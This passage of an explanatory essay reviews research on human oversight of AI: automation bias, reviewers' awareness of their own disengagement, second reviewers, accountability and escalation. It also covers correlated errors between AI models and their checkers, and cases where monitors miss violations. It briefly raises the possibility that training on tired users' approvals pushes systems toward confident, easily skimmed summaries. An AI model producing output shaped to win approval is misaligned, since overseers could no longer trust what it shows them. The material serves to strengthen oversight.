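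Newer evidence suggests that the problem is not fading, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when it was limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none of them in the 2024 analysis. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, combinations did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments shrinks that loss to −0.20.

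The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments of that kind, too few to draw a conclusion. The newer result somewhat supports giving plans to people and single actions to software, although experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

Neither analysis tested approval directly. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, usually on tasks where the AI was often wrong. An average over such tasks is weak evidence of whether someone would stop a disastrous action that occurs once in a thousand.

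### The case for keeping people involved

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept most of the fourth view's evidence but recommend nearly the opposite. Agents can do irreversible damage, and nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so someone has to judge its actions while it works. But long use of AI weakens the attention, critical thinking and expertise that this judgment requires, or as they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue for designing agents and jobs to protect those abilities, and for treating this as just as important as making agents more capable.

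Any system that calls people back in an emergency has a serious problem, which Bainbridge described in control rooms. When auto mode returns control to the user after three blocked actions, the user may have been doing something else for an hour. They have to work out what the agent was attempting and why the check blocked it, with less recent practice than someone who had been doing the work.

Plan review has a similar weakness. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, and so paid less attention to what it did.

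Mitchell and colleagues also worry that training could make review harder without anyone intending it. AI companies use people's approvals to judge and improve their systems. If a tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed summary, the approval counts as a success, and later versions of the system may produce more summaries like it. They present this as a possibility and don't measure it.

Their remedies include grouping related actions for review and having users record their own view before seeing the agent's, take scheduled breaks and regularly practice without AI. They also support limits on what agents may do and automated checks before human review. The dispute is mainly about whether automation should replace human judgment of an agent's actions or only reduce the amount of it.

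They don't test whether these measures raise the catch rate for agents, and some of their evidence on declining skills comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The argument about skills also counts against permission prompts, because a programmer who clicks "allow" two hundred times a day gets no practice at finding faults in code. A company could switch to auto mode and have its engineers spend some of the time saved working without AI.

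### Who checks the checker?

An automated check that resembles the system it checks may make the same mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a GPT model grading medical text written by another GPT model. The grader may give high marks to text with errors that neither model can detect.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how much this matters. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

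*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose each of two models accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are unrelated, both models will accept the same false claim 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 3.7%, nearly four times as often.

Using a checker from a different family of models may do little to stop both models from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 openly available models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method of reading, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates often mattered more, so a more accurate checker may be a better choice than one from a different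 family. The models judged fixed statements, and Gorbett and colleagues think errors may overlap more when one model judges another's work.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found more benefit from using different models. The study used 30 programs and documents with 150 planted errors. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

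Some checks avoid the problem by not relying on a language model's judgment. Software that compares the date of a loss with the date a policy lapsed won't misread a clause the way the claims AI might, but it only catches lapsed policies.

Whoever oversees the checker has the same problem as the clerk. They see a long run of correct decisions and have little reason to keep looking. They may also see only what the checker flags. Hossain and colleagues note that when their own monitoring software misses a violation, the reviewer never sees it. Adding another checker to watch the first creates the same problem for whoever oversees the new one.

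*AutoAnalysis* also has this difficulty. Vaccaro and colleagues used GPT models to choose papers and extract results, then had a Claude model audit samples of 30 papers at each stage. The auditor agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked small samples themselves and warn that agreement between two models doesn't establish that either is right.

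A person can stop the regress by testing the checker instead of watching it. Anthropic tested auto mode on 1,053 dangerous commands, and nobody had to approve its ordinary decisions. An insurer could run a similar test every month, and a manager could give it full attention because it would be short and contain known errors. But such a test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to include. If it leaves out lapsed policies, a checker that never notices them can let them through in every queue at once, not just in the one queue that a single clerk handles.

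## Can reviewers tell when they have stopped thinking?

Suppose a manager stops a clerk halfway through the afternoon's queue and asks whether the clerk is still checking the drafts. A clerk who has cut back may sincerely answer yes on the first view, but could usually report having cut back on the second.

Few experimenters have asked participants the manager's question. Most experiments measure something close to it, and readers can easily mistake the results for an answer.

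### Confidence, accuracy and engagement

Confidence in an answer is how sure the clerk feels that this claim should be paid. Knowledge of one's accuracy is how well the clerk can estimate how many of their decisions are right, or identify which ones are wrong. Knowledge of one's engagement is the clerk's ability to tell whether a decision depended on their own assessment.

Suppose a clerk approves 100 drafts, 2 of which are wrong, without opening a single file. The clerk feels sure of each one, correctly guesses that 98 are right, and knows that they opened nothing. A colleague with the same confidence and the same correct guess may believe they checked every claim. Measuring confidence or accuracy would not distinguish the two. Conversely, a clerk can struggle with an exclusion clause for an hour and know they have thought hard, yet have no idea whether they got it right.

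Researchers usually use one of two methods to test how well people know their own accuracy. One is to ask people to estimate their total score, then compare the estimate with the real score. The other is to ask for a confidence rating after each answer and check whether the ratings are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A common measure for the second method is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence predicts correctness no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every right answer has a higher rating than every wrong one.

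### Looking at circuit boards without seeing the defects

The experiment closest to the manager's question is about factory inspection. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Each picture was blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of the board they uncovered and how long they took.

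About half of the students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected first, with a red mark on every defect it had found. The researchers had actually prepared the marks, which covered all 72 defects in the first three blocks of pictures but missed five of the 24 in the last block.

The two groups looked alike on every measure of effort. Both uncovered around 90% of each board, and both sped up from about 19 seconds a picture to about 11. Afterwards both groups strongly agreed that they had put a lot of effort into the search. They also thought they had done a very good job and felt responsible for the task, and none of these ratings differed significantly between the groups. But of the five defects that the robot Panda had missed, students working alone found 4.2 on average (about 85%), while students following Panda found 3.3 (about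 66%) and so missed more than twice as many.

The other 91 defects could not have revealed this, because Panda had marked them correctly. A student would leave a correct mark in place whether they had studied the crack or only glanced at the mark. The student's own inspection affected the result only where Panda was wrong. If Panda had made no errors, the two groups would have appeared equally diligent.

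Cymek and colleagues think the students following Panda kept up the routine of moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what it uncovered. They point to a similar finding in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), where people working with an automated aid called up the information that would have exposed its mistake and still missed the mistake. These people also did not know what information they had opened. Cymek and colleagues also cite a study in which most airline pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but failed to notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

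A claims clerk could easily open the policy, scroll to the exclusions and approve the draft without thinking about them, and still truthfully say that they had looked at the policy.

### Did the students know?

The self-ratings didn't differ significantly between groups, which suggests that students following Panda didn't realise they were inspecting less well. This is weak evidence, because an experiment this small can easily miss a real difference. If following Panda had lowered self-rated effort by half a standard deviation, a study with about 20 people in each group would fail to detect it about two times in three.

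The ratings also covered the whole 90-minute session. Panda had missed nothing in three-quarters of the pictures, and a student whose attention varied might reasonably have described the session overall as hard work. Both groups gave middling answers when asked whether they had put in less effort as the task went on, which suggests they had noticed some change. A student who knew they had made little effort might also not have wanted to tell the researchers.

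The gap in defects found is uncertain too. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The formal comparisons of area and time also left out the last block, which had the missed defects, though both groups' averages for that block were similar.

The gap could also have arisen without any loss of effort. Students working alone had spent three blocks finding defects themselves. Students following Panda had gone through 240 pictures without an unmarked defect, so they had less practice at finding one and good reason to think unmarked defects were rare. Research on rare targets shows that that alone makes people miss more. If this explains the gap, the students who said they had worked hard were right about their effort but mistaken in thinking they had also done a very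 good job.

The experiment shows that area searched, time spent and self-rated effort can all look normal while the catch rate is lower. It doesn't establish that people misjudged their own engagement, because nobody measured engagement separately from its results. Cymek and colleagues propose using brain recordings to measure it in future.

### What people know about their accuracy with AI

Experiments with chatbots are larger, but most measure confidence or accuracy. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people attempted 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, they solved 13.0 and thought they had solved 16.5. The paper was published in 2026 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.

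People overestimated their scores by much the same amount without AI as with it, so an overestimate of three and a half problems out of 20 is weaker evidence for the first view than it sounds. In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues had 245 people solve the problems with ChatGPT and 207 without it, and promised both groups a small bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

| | Problems solved | Own estimate | Overestimate | AUC |
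|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 0.62 |
| Without ChatGPT | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 0.61 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores, but they still judged their own accuracy about as poorly as before. The first study seemed to show that AI made people more overconfident, but its comparison group came from an earlier experiment by other researchers.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a newer experiment with 704 people, also found no clear harm. People in every group underestimated their score on a final test, by about half a question after working with AI and by nearly one question without it. The differences among the five groups could easily be due to chance. The difference in AUC, 0.70 with AI and 0.75 without, was not significant either.

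There is little reason to think that AI damages people's general sense of how accurate they are. But that sense is weak even without AI, which is a problem for an office that relies on clerks to escalate the cases they doubt. With an AUC of 0.62, a clerk would feel less sure of a wrong decision than of a right one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

AI does affect confidence, as Shaw and Nave found with their faulty chatbot. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to write plans for events such as a camping trip or an office recruitment day. In an experiment with 300 people, those randomly assigned to receive AI advice became more confident in the AI and in their own planning.

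The researchers had deliberately cut a key step from the advice. People who chose to see the advice, or who relied on it heavily, wrote more detailed plans but missed key information. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that these participants didn't check the advice thoroughly. That is plausible, but someone can check a plan carefully and still not think of the missing step. People who rely on advice may also differ from those who don't. The ratings measured confidence, and a person can be confident in a plan while knowing that most of it came from a machine.

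### The developers who thought AI had made them faster

In a well-known study from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, programmers misjudged how AI affected their speed. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%.

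The developers logged their own minutes on every task, so they knew how long each one took, but they misjudged how long the tasks would have taken without AI. A developer could make this mistake while fully engaged in every task. The trial didn't measure whether developers knew how hard they were thinking.

This is relevant to reviewers because whether a clerk was engaged also depends on a hypothetical, what the clerk would have done with a wrong draft. The developers had worked on tasks with and without AI and had recorded their times, yet they still got the direction of the effect wrong. A clerk has less evidence to judge by, because clerks rarely find out which drafts were wrong.

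The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) measured 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. With AI allowed, tasks took 18% less time for developers from the original trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both estimates were uncertain enough to include no change. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

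In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast (METR, 2026). METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff knew about the earlier misjudgment and corrected for it. If so, telling reviewers how far off such estimates tend to be might make theirs more realistic, but nobody has checked the staff's answers against their output.

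### Misremembering whose idea it was

Managers and auditors often ask about a decision long after a clerk made it. By then the clerk may have forgotten what came from the AI, even if they knew at the time.

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think up 40 short ideas for problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then write a sentence about each. A chatbot supplied half of the ideas and helped with half of the sentences. About a week later, participants saw the sentences again and had to say whether the idea behind each was their own or came with AI support.

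| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% |

People who had pasted in an AI's idea from the chat window and put it into their own words correctly identified its source less than half the time a week later. This is worse than chance, which means they usually remembered the idea as their own. They also overestimated how well they had done on this memory test, although they felt less certain about items where AI had played a part.

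Some offices ask clerks to write their own reason under a decision the AI has drafted. This puts the clerk in roughly the position of someone who writes a sentence from an AI's idea. Writing the reason may help at the time if it prompts the clerk to check the file. If it doesn't, the clerk may later remember the decision as one they reached themselves. However, Zindulka and colleagues studied brainstorming, where people might care less about who thought of an idea than a clerk would about who decided to refuse a claim.

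### People who know they have handed over the thinking

Many people readily say that they let the AI do the work. At the end of their first study, Fernandes and colleagues asked 246 people how they had used ChatGPT. The researchers counted 145 (59%) who described relying on it heavily, for example by pasting in the question and taking the answer. Some said they had "blindly trusted" it. Another 53 said they had used it only to verify answers they had worked out themselves. The chat records fit the accounts of heavy reliance. Of 11,944 prompts, 3,074 remained after the researchers filtered out those that mostly repeated the test questions.

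These people knew they had stopped reasoning, which counts against a strong version of the first view. Yet the 145 heavy users still overestimated their accuracy, thinking they had solved 16.8 problems when they had solved 13.0. Such an overestimate therefore doesn't prove that people can't tell when they have stopped thinking.

Other studies also suggest that people notice when they try less. Cymek and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. Those paired with the robot tended to report the least effort, although they filled as many bags as the others. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* summarises a survey of 319 office workers by Lee and colleagues, in which people with more trust in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking.

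But a survey detects only the lapses people notice. Someone who drifted off without realising would report normal effort. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* found only 21 empirical papers on AI among 584, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. Much of the research on whether AI makes people think less therefore assumes that they can tell when they are thinking less.

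The two sets of findings may be compatible. People can remember pasting a question into ChatGPT or leaving a file unopened. But a student who still moves the mouse over every board while taking in less of what it shows has done nothing different that they could notice or recall. If so, the second view describes clerks who skip steps, and the first describes clerks who go through every step without taking it in. The evidence fits this account, though nobody has tested it. If it is right, offices that require more steps, such as opening the policy before approving, may turn a lapse that clerks could admit into one they don't notice.

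### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies repeatedly asked people whether they were checking while also testing whether they actually were. An experiment could do both by asking reviewers at random times and planting errors for them to catch.

Clerks would work through an ordinary queue of claims containing a few planted mistakes that almost everyone catches when told to look for them, such as a policy that lapsed before the storm. At random moments, they would answer an on-screen question, "On the last claim, did you compare the draft with the file, or go with the draft?" The question shouldn't be about attention, because a clerk can read a draft attentively without judging it.

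Researchers should ask the question after a correct draft and plant an error one or two claims later. A clerk who has just caught a lapsed policy knows from the catch that they were checking, so asking at that point would make clerks seem more self-aware than they are. Researchers could then compare the answers clerks gave shortly before errors they caught with those they gave shortly before errors they missed.

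Suppose clerks said they were checking before 90% of the errors they caught. If they also said so before 88% of the errors they missed, their reports would be nearly useless, as the first view predicts. If they said so before only 30% of the misses, a manager who had thought a clerk 50% likely to catch the next error could raise that estimate to 75% on hearing that the clerk was checking. Distinguishing a rate of 90% before catches from 75% before misses with reasonable reliability would take about 100 caught errors and 100 missed ones, and more in practice because answers from the same clerk tend to be alike.

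Clerks might know that they have stopped thinking but not want to say so. To find out, researchers could promise half of them that their employer would never see their answers, and pay that half for answers that correctly predicted the errors they caught. If that half's answers were better predictors than the other half's, some clerks in the other half were probably hiding what they knew.

The experiment should also include Nisbett and Wilson's test, using software to predict the same misses from only how long a clerk spent on each claim, what they opened and how far into the shift they were. If the software did as well as the clerks, the clerks' answers would show no special knowledge of their own minds, and the office could use the software without interrupting anyone.

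Another group should work through the same queue without being asked any questions, because asking "did you compare the draft with the file?" may itself prompt people to check the file. If the clerks who were asked caught more errors than this group, an office might want to keep asking the question even if the answers turned out to be useless.

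## Do second reviewers, named owners and escalation tiers add judgment?

If clerks can't always tell when they have stopped checking, an insurer might add a second clerk to approve each decision, a manager responsible for the results, and a panel to decide doubtful claims. An extra layer adds judgment only if it corrects some wrong decisions.

### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose one reviewer catches 70% of wrong drafts and misses 30%. If a second reviewer is equally good, and their misses are independent of the first's, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of wrong drafts. Together they catch 91%, and a third such reviewer raises this to 97.3%. In general, *n* independent reviewers who each catch a fraction *c* of errors will together catch 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ of them.

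A second reviewer helps only by catching wrong drafts that the first missed. Suppose the first reviewer stops 140 of 200 wrong drafts and passes 60. A second reviewer who catches 70% of those 60 stops another 42, which brings the total to 182, or 91%. One who sees the first approval and catches half as many stops 21, for a total of 161, or about 80%. One who signs whatever the first reviewer signed stops none, even though the log shows two approvals.

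The first reviewer may also check less carefully, knowing that someone will look again. If working in a pair cut each reviewer's catch rate from 70% to 45%, together they would catch about 70% of errors, no more than one person working alone. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, cites Scott Sagan's argument that adding people can eventually make a system less reliable. For example, if each additional reviewer lowered everyone's catch rate by 15 percentage points, two reviewers would catch about 80% of errors, three about 78%, and four only 68%.

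Reviewers who never meet can still miss the same errors because they read the same AI draft. Suppose half of the errors are obvious, and each reviewer catches 95% of them. The other half come with such a plausible reason that each reviewer catches only 45%. Each reviewer catches 70% overall, but two together catch about 85%, instead of the 91% they would catch if their misses were independent. Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second wouldn't help here, because the draft misleads them both.

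### Two people searching the same images

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested how much a second inspector adds. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for a letter E among similar-looking Fs and visual noise. One image in ten contained an E. As in the circuit-board study, participants uncovered each blurred image with the mouse. A coloured frame put them under mild time pressure.

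In the first experiment, 60 people either worked alone or believed they were working as the first or second member of a team. Neither member saw the other's marks. Their computers weren't really connected, and Cymek formed the teams afterwards by combining people's results.

In the second experiment, with 57 people, first inspectors knew that a partner would see their marks. Second inspectors saw marks supposedly made by a partner. Cymek had prepared these marks, covering every target in the first three-quarters of the images and none of the nine targets in the last quarter.

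| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: targets found | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Marks visible: seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Marks visible: targets found in last quarter | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| Marks visible: false alarms per person or team | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

The blinded teams found 71% of the targets, about as many as expected from two people searching independently. If two people each found 40% of the targets and their misses were unrelated, they would find about 64% between them. The teams exceeded that because their members individually did somewhat better than people working alone, though that difference could be chance. On average, members of the blinded teams did not search significantly less of each image, or for significantly less time, than people working alone.

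With the marks visible, second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, first inspectors 8.9 and people working alone 7.6. Neither first nor second inspectors differed significantly from people working alone, so the gap between them isn't clear evidence of social loafing, which is when people put less effort into a task because they share it. First inspectors may have taken longer because someone was going to see their work. When their partner's marks stopped appearing, second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone.

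The 67% for teams in that experiment is somewhat artificial, because it combines first inspectors' finds with those of second inspectors who hadn't seen them. Second inspectors also searched slightly more of each image towards the end, which Cymek attributes to their partner's misses. A real colleague who missed one target in twenty would give second inspectors much less warning.

Second inspectors seem to have been partly aware that they were trying less. Inspectors in all three groups tended to agree that they had made the maximum effort, with an average rating of 5.89 out of 7. But when asked whether they had worked as hard as they would have alone, second inspectors agreed less (5.18) than first inspectors (6.12). They also admitted a little more often to relying on their partner for a short rest. Cymek concludes that the change was a conscious decision or strategy, such as a "quick-check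 mentality", which would support the second view. But the evidence is thin, because the first difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051) and the second could easily be chance.

### When a second person adds little

The people in those experiments had only one task, but in a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey, which Cymek summarises, participants checked the quality of chemicals while also doing two other tasks. Second checkers who saw a highly reliable partner's verdicts checked much less and caught fewer defects. They didn't put the saved effort into the work they alone were responsible for. When partners couldn't see each other's verdicts, neither cut back. In both versions, pairs still caught more defects than individuals, so the second checker's reduced effort offset only part of the gain from working in pairs.

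In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), two people monitored the same automated system while doing other work. Participants who expected only their team's performance to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so their combined results were no better than one person's. Participants who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals.

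In a 2016 experiment by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 36 participants each saw 144 automated decisions. People working alone fully checked 112 of them on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Two people who each checked 112 at random would have covered about 137 between them, but the real pairs covered 125. The researchers found no significant difference between the pairs' 125 and the 112 checked by people working alone, and concluded that loafing had cancelled the benefit of a second person. With so few participants, however, they could easily have missed a real gain.

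Skitka reports in *Automation* that a second person made no detectable difference in a flight-simulator experiment. Students flew either alone or in crews of two, 48 of each, with a monitoring aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. On average they missed 1.85 of the six events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, so their attention was divided too.

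Telling the students that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't significantly help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who learned about these two kinds of error beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training), but missed just as many events.

People also adjust their effort to how reliable they think their partner is. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied people checking documents for errors. According to Cymek's summary, people spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already reviewed the document, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable.

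A second clerk in a claims office is likely to see a colleague's approval, have a queue of their own and seldom find that the colleague was wrong. Second checkers have cut back most under these conditions. The insurer could hide the first decision from the second clerk, but the benefit may be small. The teams in Cymek's 2024 study did about equally well with and without visible marks. She also cites a study of real breast screening in which second readers who could not see the first reading caught marginally more cancers but also raised slightly more false alarms.

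### Does answering for a decision make people check?

An insurer names an owner partly in the hope that a person who has to answer for a decision will take more care over it. Some experiments support this. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that people who were accountable for accuracy were less likely to follow a machine's recommendation when evidence contradicted it. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with help from an automated aid. Those whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable.

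Professionals may respond differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots on simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. But the pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. If feeling accountable does matter, an insurer can't create that feeling just by entering a name in a register.

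The effect also depends on whom people answer to and when they learn that they will have to justify themselves. Sluga's *Hour of Judgment* reviews four decades of experiments, many of them by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. People who know what their audience wants tend to move towards it. People who don't know tend to think more self-critically if they are told in advance that they will have to justify their decision. People who find out only after deciding tend to defend what they have done.

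A clerk usually knows that the manager wants an empty queue, so being accountable to that manager may make the clerk work faster rather than more carefully. If the manager asks for reasons only after a customer complains, the clerk is likely to look for ways to defend the original decision. Telling the clerk beforehand to expect questions from someone with no stake in the queue would be closer to the conditions in which accountability has helped.

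### Answering for the result or for the method

People can be held accountable for whether a decision was right (outcome accountability) or for how they reached it (process accountability). Researchers long favoured process accountability because many laboratory studies suggested that it made people think more carefully, while pressure to get results made them anxious or defensive.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, found nearly the opposite over a longer period. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Over ten months, participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. One group was held accountable for following guidelines on good forecasting. Another received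 the same guidelines but was held accountable only for accuracy. A third group was held accountable for both, and a control group for neither.

Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the control group. Those held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for following the guidelines, and their lead grew with time. But people who had to explain their method shared knowledge more effectively, which helped others forecast better. Sluga's own experiments were more favourable to outcome accountability than earlier research, and suggested that the results depend heavily on how an organisation sets up that accountability.

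Forecasters eventually learn what happened, but an insurer can't hold clerks accountable for outcomes it doesn't measure. If it relies on complaints, it will hear from customers it wrongly refused and seldom from those it overpaid. A clerk who wants to avoid blame would do best to approve every payment and look hard only at refusals. Process accountability doesn't require measuring outcomes, but Chang and colleagues point out that following standard practice also protects people when results are bad. A clerk could satisfy process accountability by completing the checklist.

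Accountability can also make people intervene too much. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility* (2022) concludes that people who work with systems much better than themselves may interfere more than necessary and worsen the overall results. Managers may also blame these people for bad outcomes even when trusting the system was right. A clerk who expects such blame has a reason to reject sound drafts.

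All of these experiments made the person doing the task accountable. In many organisations the named owner is a manager who never sees the individual claims, and the results don't show how naming a manager affects a clerk's checking. The manager may add judgment in other ways, such as shortening the queue. Feedback on each clerk's own performance has better experimental support, because it restored the benefit of a second person in Cymek's 2018 study.

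Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered a trial that should help separate the effects of different parts of accountability. Participants will forecast product demand with an AI tool. The first experiment varies whether the participant or an outside team is responsible for the tool's errors. The second will separate taking the blame for errors, having one's performance monitored, and being able to challenge the AI's output. The trial runs until December 2027 and has no results yet.

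### Escalation needs someone to have a doubt

A hard claim reaches the panel only if a clerk notices that they are unsure about it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro tested how AI advice affects people's willingness to admit such doubt. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. Some participants could also get an answer from an AI system, which was nearly always wrong because the researchers had chosen details that online text rarely mentions.

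The table shows how often people said "I don't know" or otherwise declined to answer. Where money was at stake, they gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
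| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (AI answer shown automatically) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (AI answer shown automatically) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In Experiment 2, when no money was at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 among people without AI and 75.9 among those with it. Yet in the experiments without money at stake, only 9.2% of answers from people with AI were right, compared with 27.5% from people without it. Some people must therefore have accepted a wrong answer from the AI to a question they would otherwise have got right.

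Money did little to restore people's willingness to decline. Even when the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. Marcoccia and colleagues infer from the partial recovery that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment rather than their capacity to use it. They leave open whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer once they had one, or lost the feeling of doubt because the answer was fluent. Only the last explanation would directly support the first view.

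If 1,000 hard claims reached a claims office and clerks referred those they would honestly answer with "I don't know", then at the rates in experiment 1b the panel would receive 440 claims from clerks working without AI and 30 from clerks with AI drafts. Clerks would approve the drafts for the other 410 themselves. The panel's backlog would disappear, and the manager might take this as a sign that the AI handles hard claims well.

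That could be true. Suppose the panel decides 95% of hard claims correctly, and that clerks who don't refer a claim follow the AI's draft. If the drafts are correct for 60% of those 410 claims, the office sends out 164 wrong decisions, compared with about 21 if the panel had decided them. If the drafts are correct for 98%, about eight decisions are wrong, and the office is better off without the referrals. The manager can't use the AI's overall error rate to tell which is happening, because the claims hard enough to refer are probably the ones it gets wrong most often.

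The fall from 440 to 30 is also the largest in the five experiments. Referrals would fall from 170 to 10 at experiment 2's rates without money at stake, and from 410 to 80 at experiment 3's rates with money at stake.

Film trivia differs from claims handling. A clerk who doubts a draft can open the policy, while someone who doesn't remember a uniform has nothing similar to consult. Adjusters also know from training which kinds of claim they should refer. But declining a film question embarrasses nobody, whereas a clerk who refers a claim uses a colleague's time and may worry about looking incompetent, so referrals might start well below 44% even without AI. The biggest difference is that the AI in these experiments was almost always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether doubt falls as much when the advice is usually right. A good record would give clerks more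 reason to trust the drafts, so the fall could be just as large, but more of it would be justified.

The number of referrals matters less than whether they include the drafts that are wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on ways of presenting AI advice, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. Correct advice may have been more common, so these figures don't show that people chose at random. But changing how the advice was presented affected how often people followed it, not how well they told good advice from bad. Overriding the AI isn't the same as referring a case, but both usually begin with a doubt, so an office that urges its clerks to refer more claims may send the panel many more sound drafts and a few more wrong ones.

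The panel has an advantage over a second clerk who looks at every claim, because people are better at finding errors when errors are more common. Errors are more common among referred claims than in the ordinary queue if clerks' doubts are even slightly better than chance. An office can also have the software choose which claims to refer, as Allianz does in its German pet insurance. The panel then no longer depends on the clerk's doubt, but it still won't see a claim that the AI gets wrong with high confidence.

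## What approval records show in real organisations

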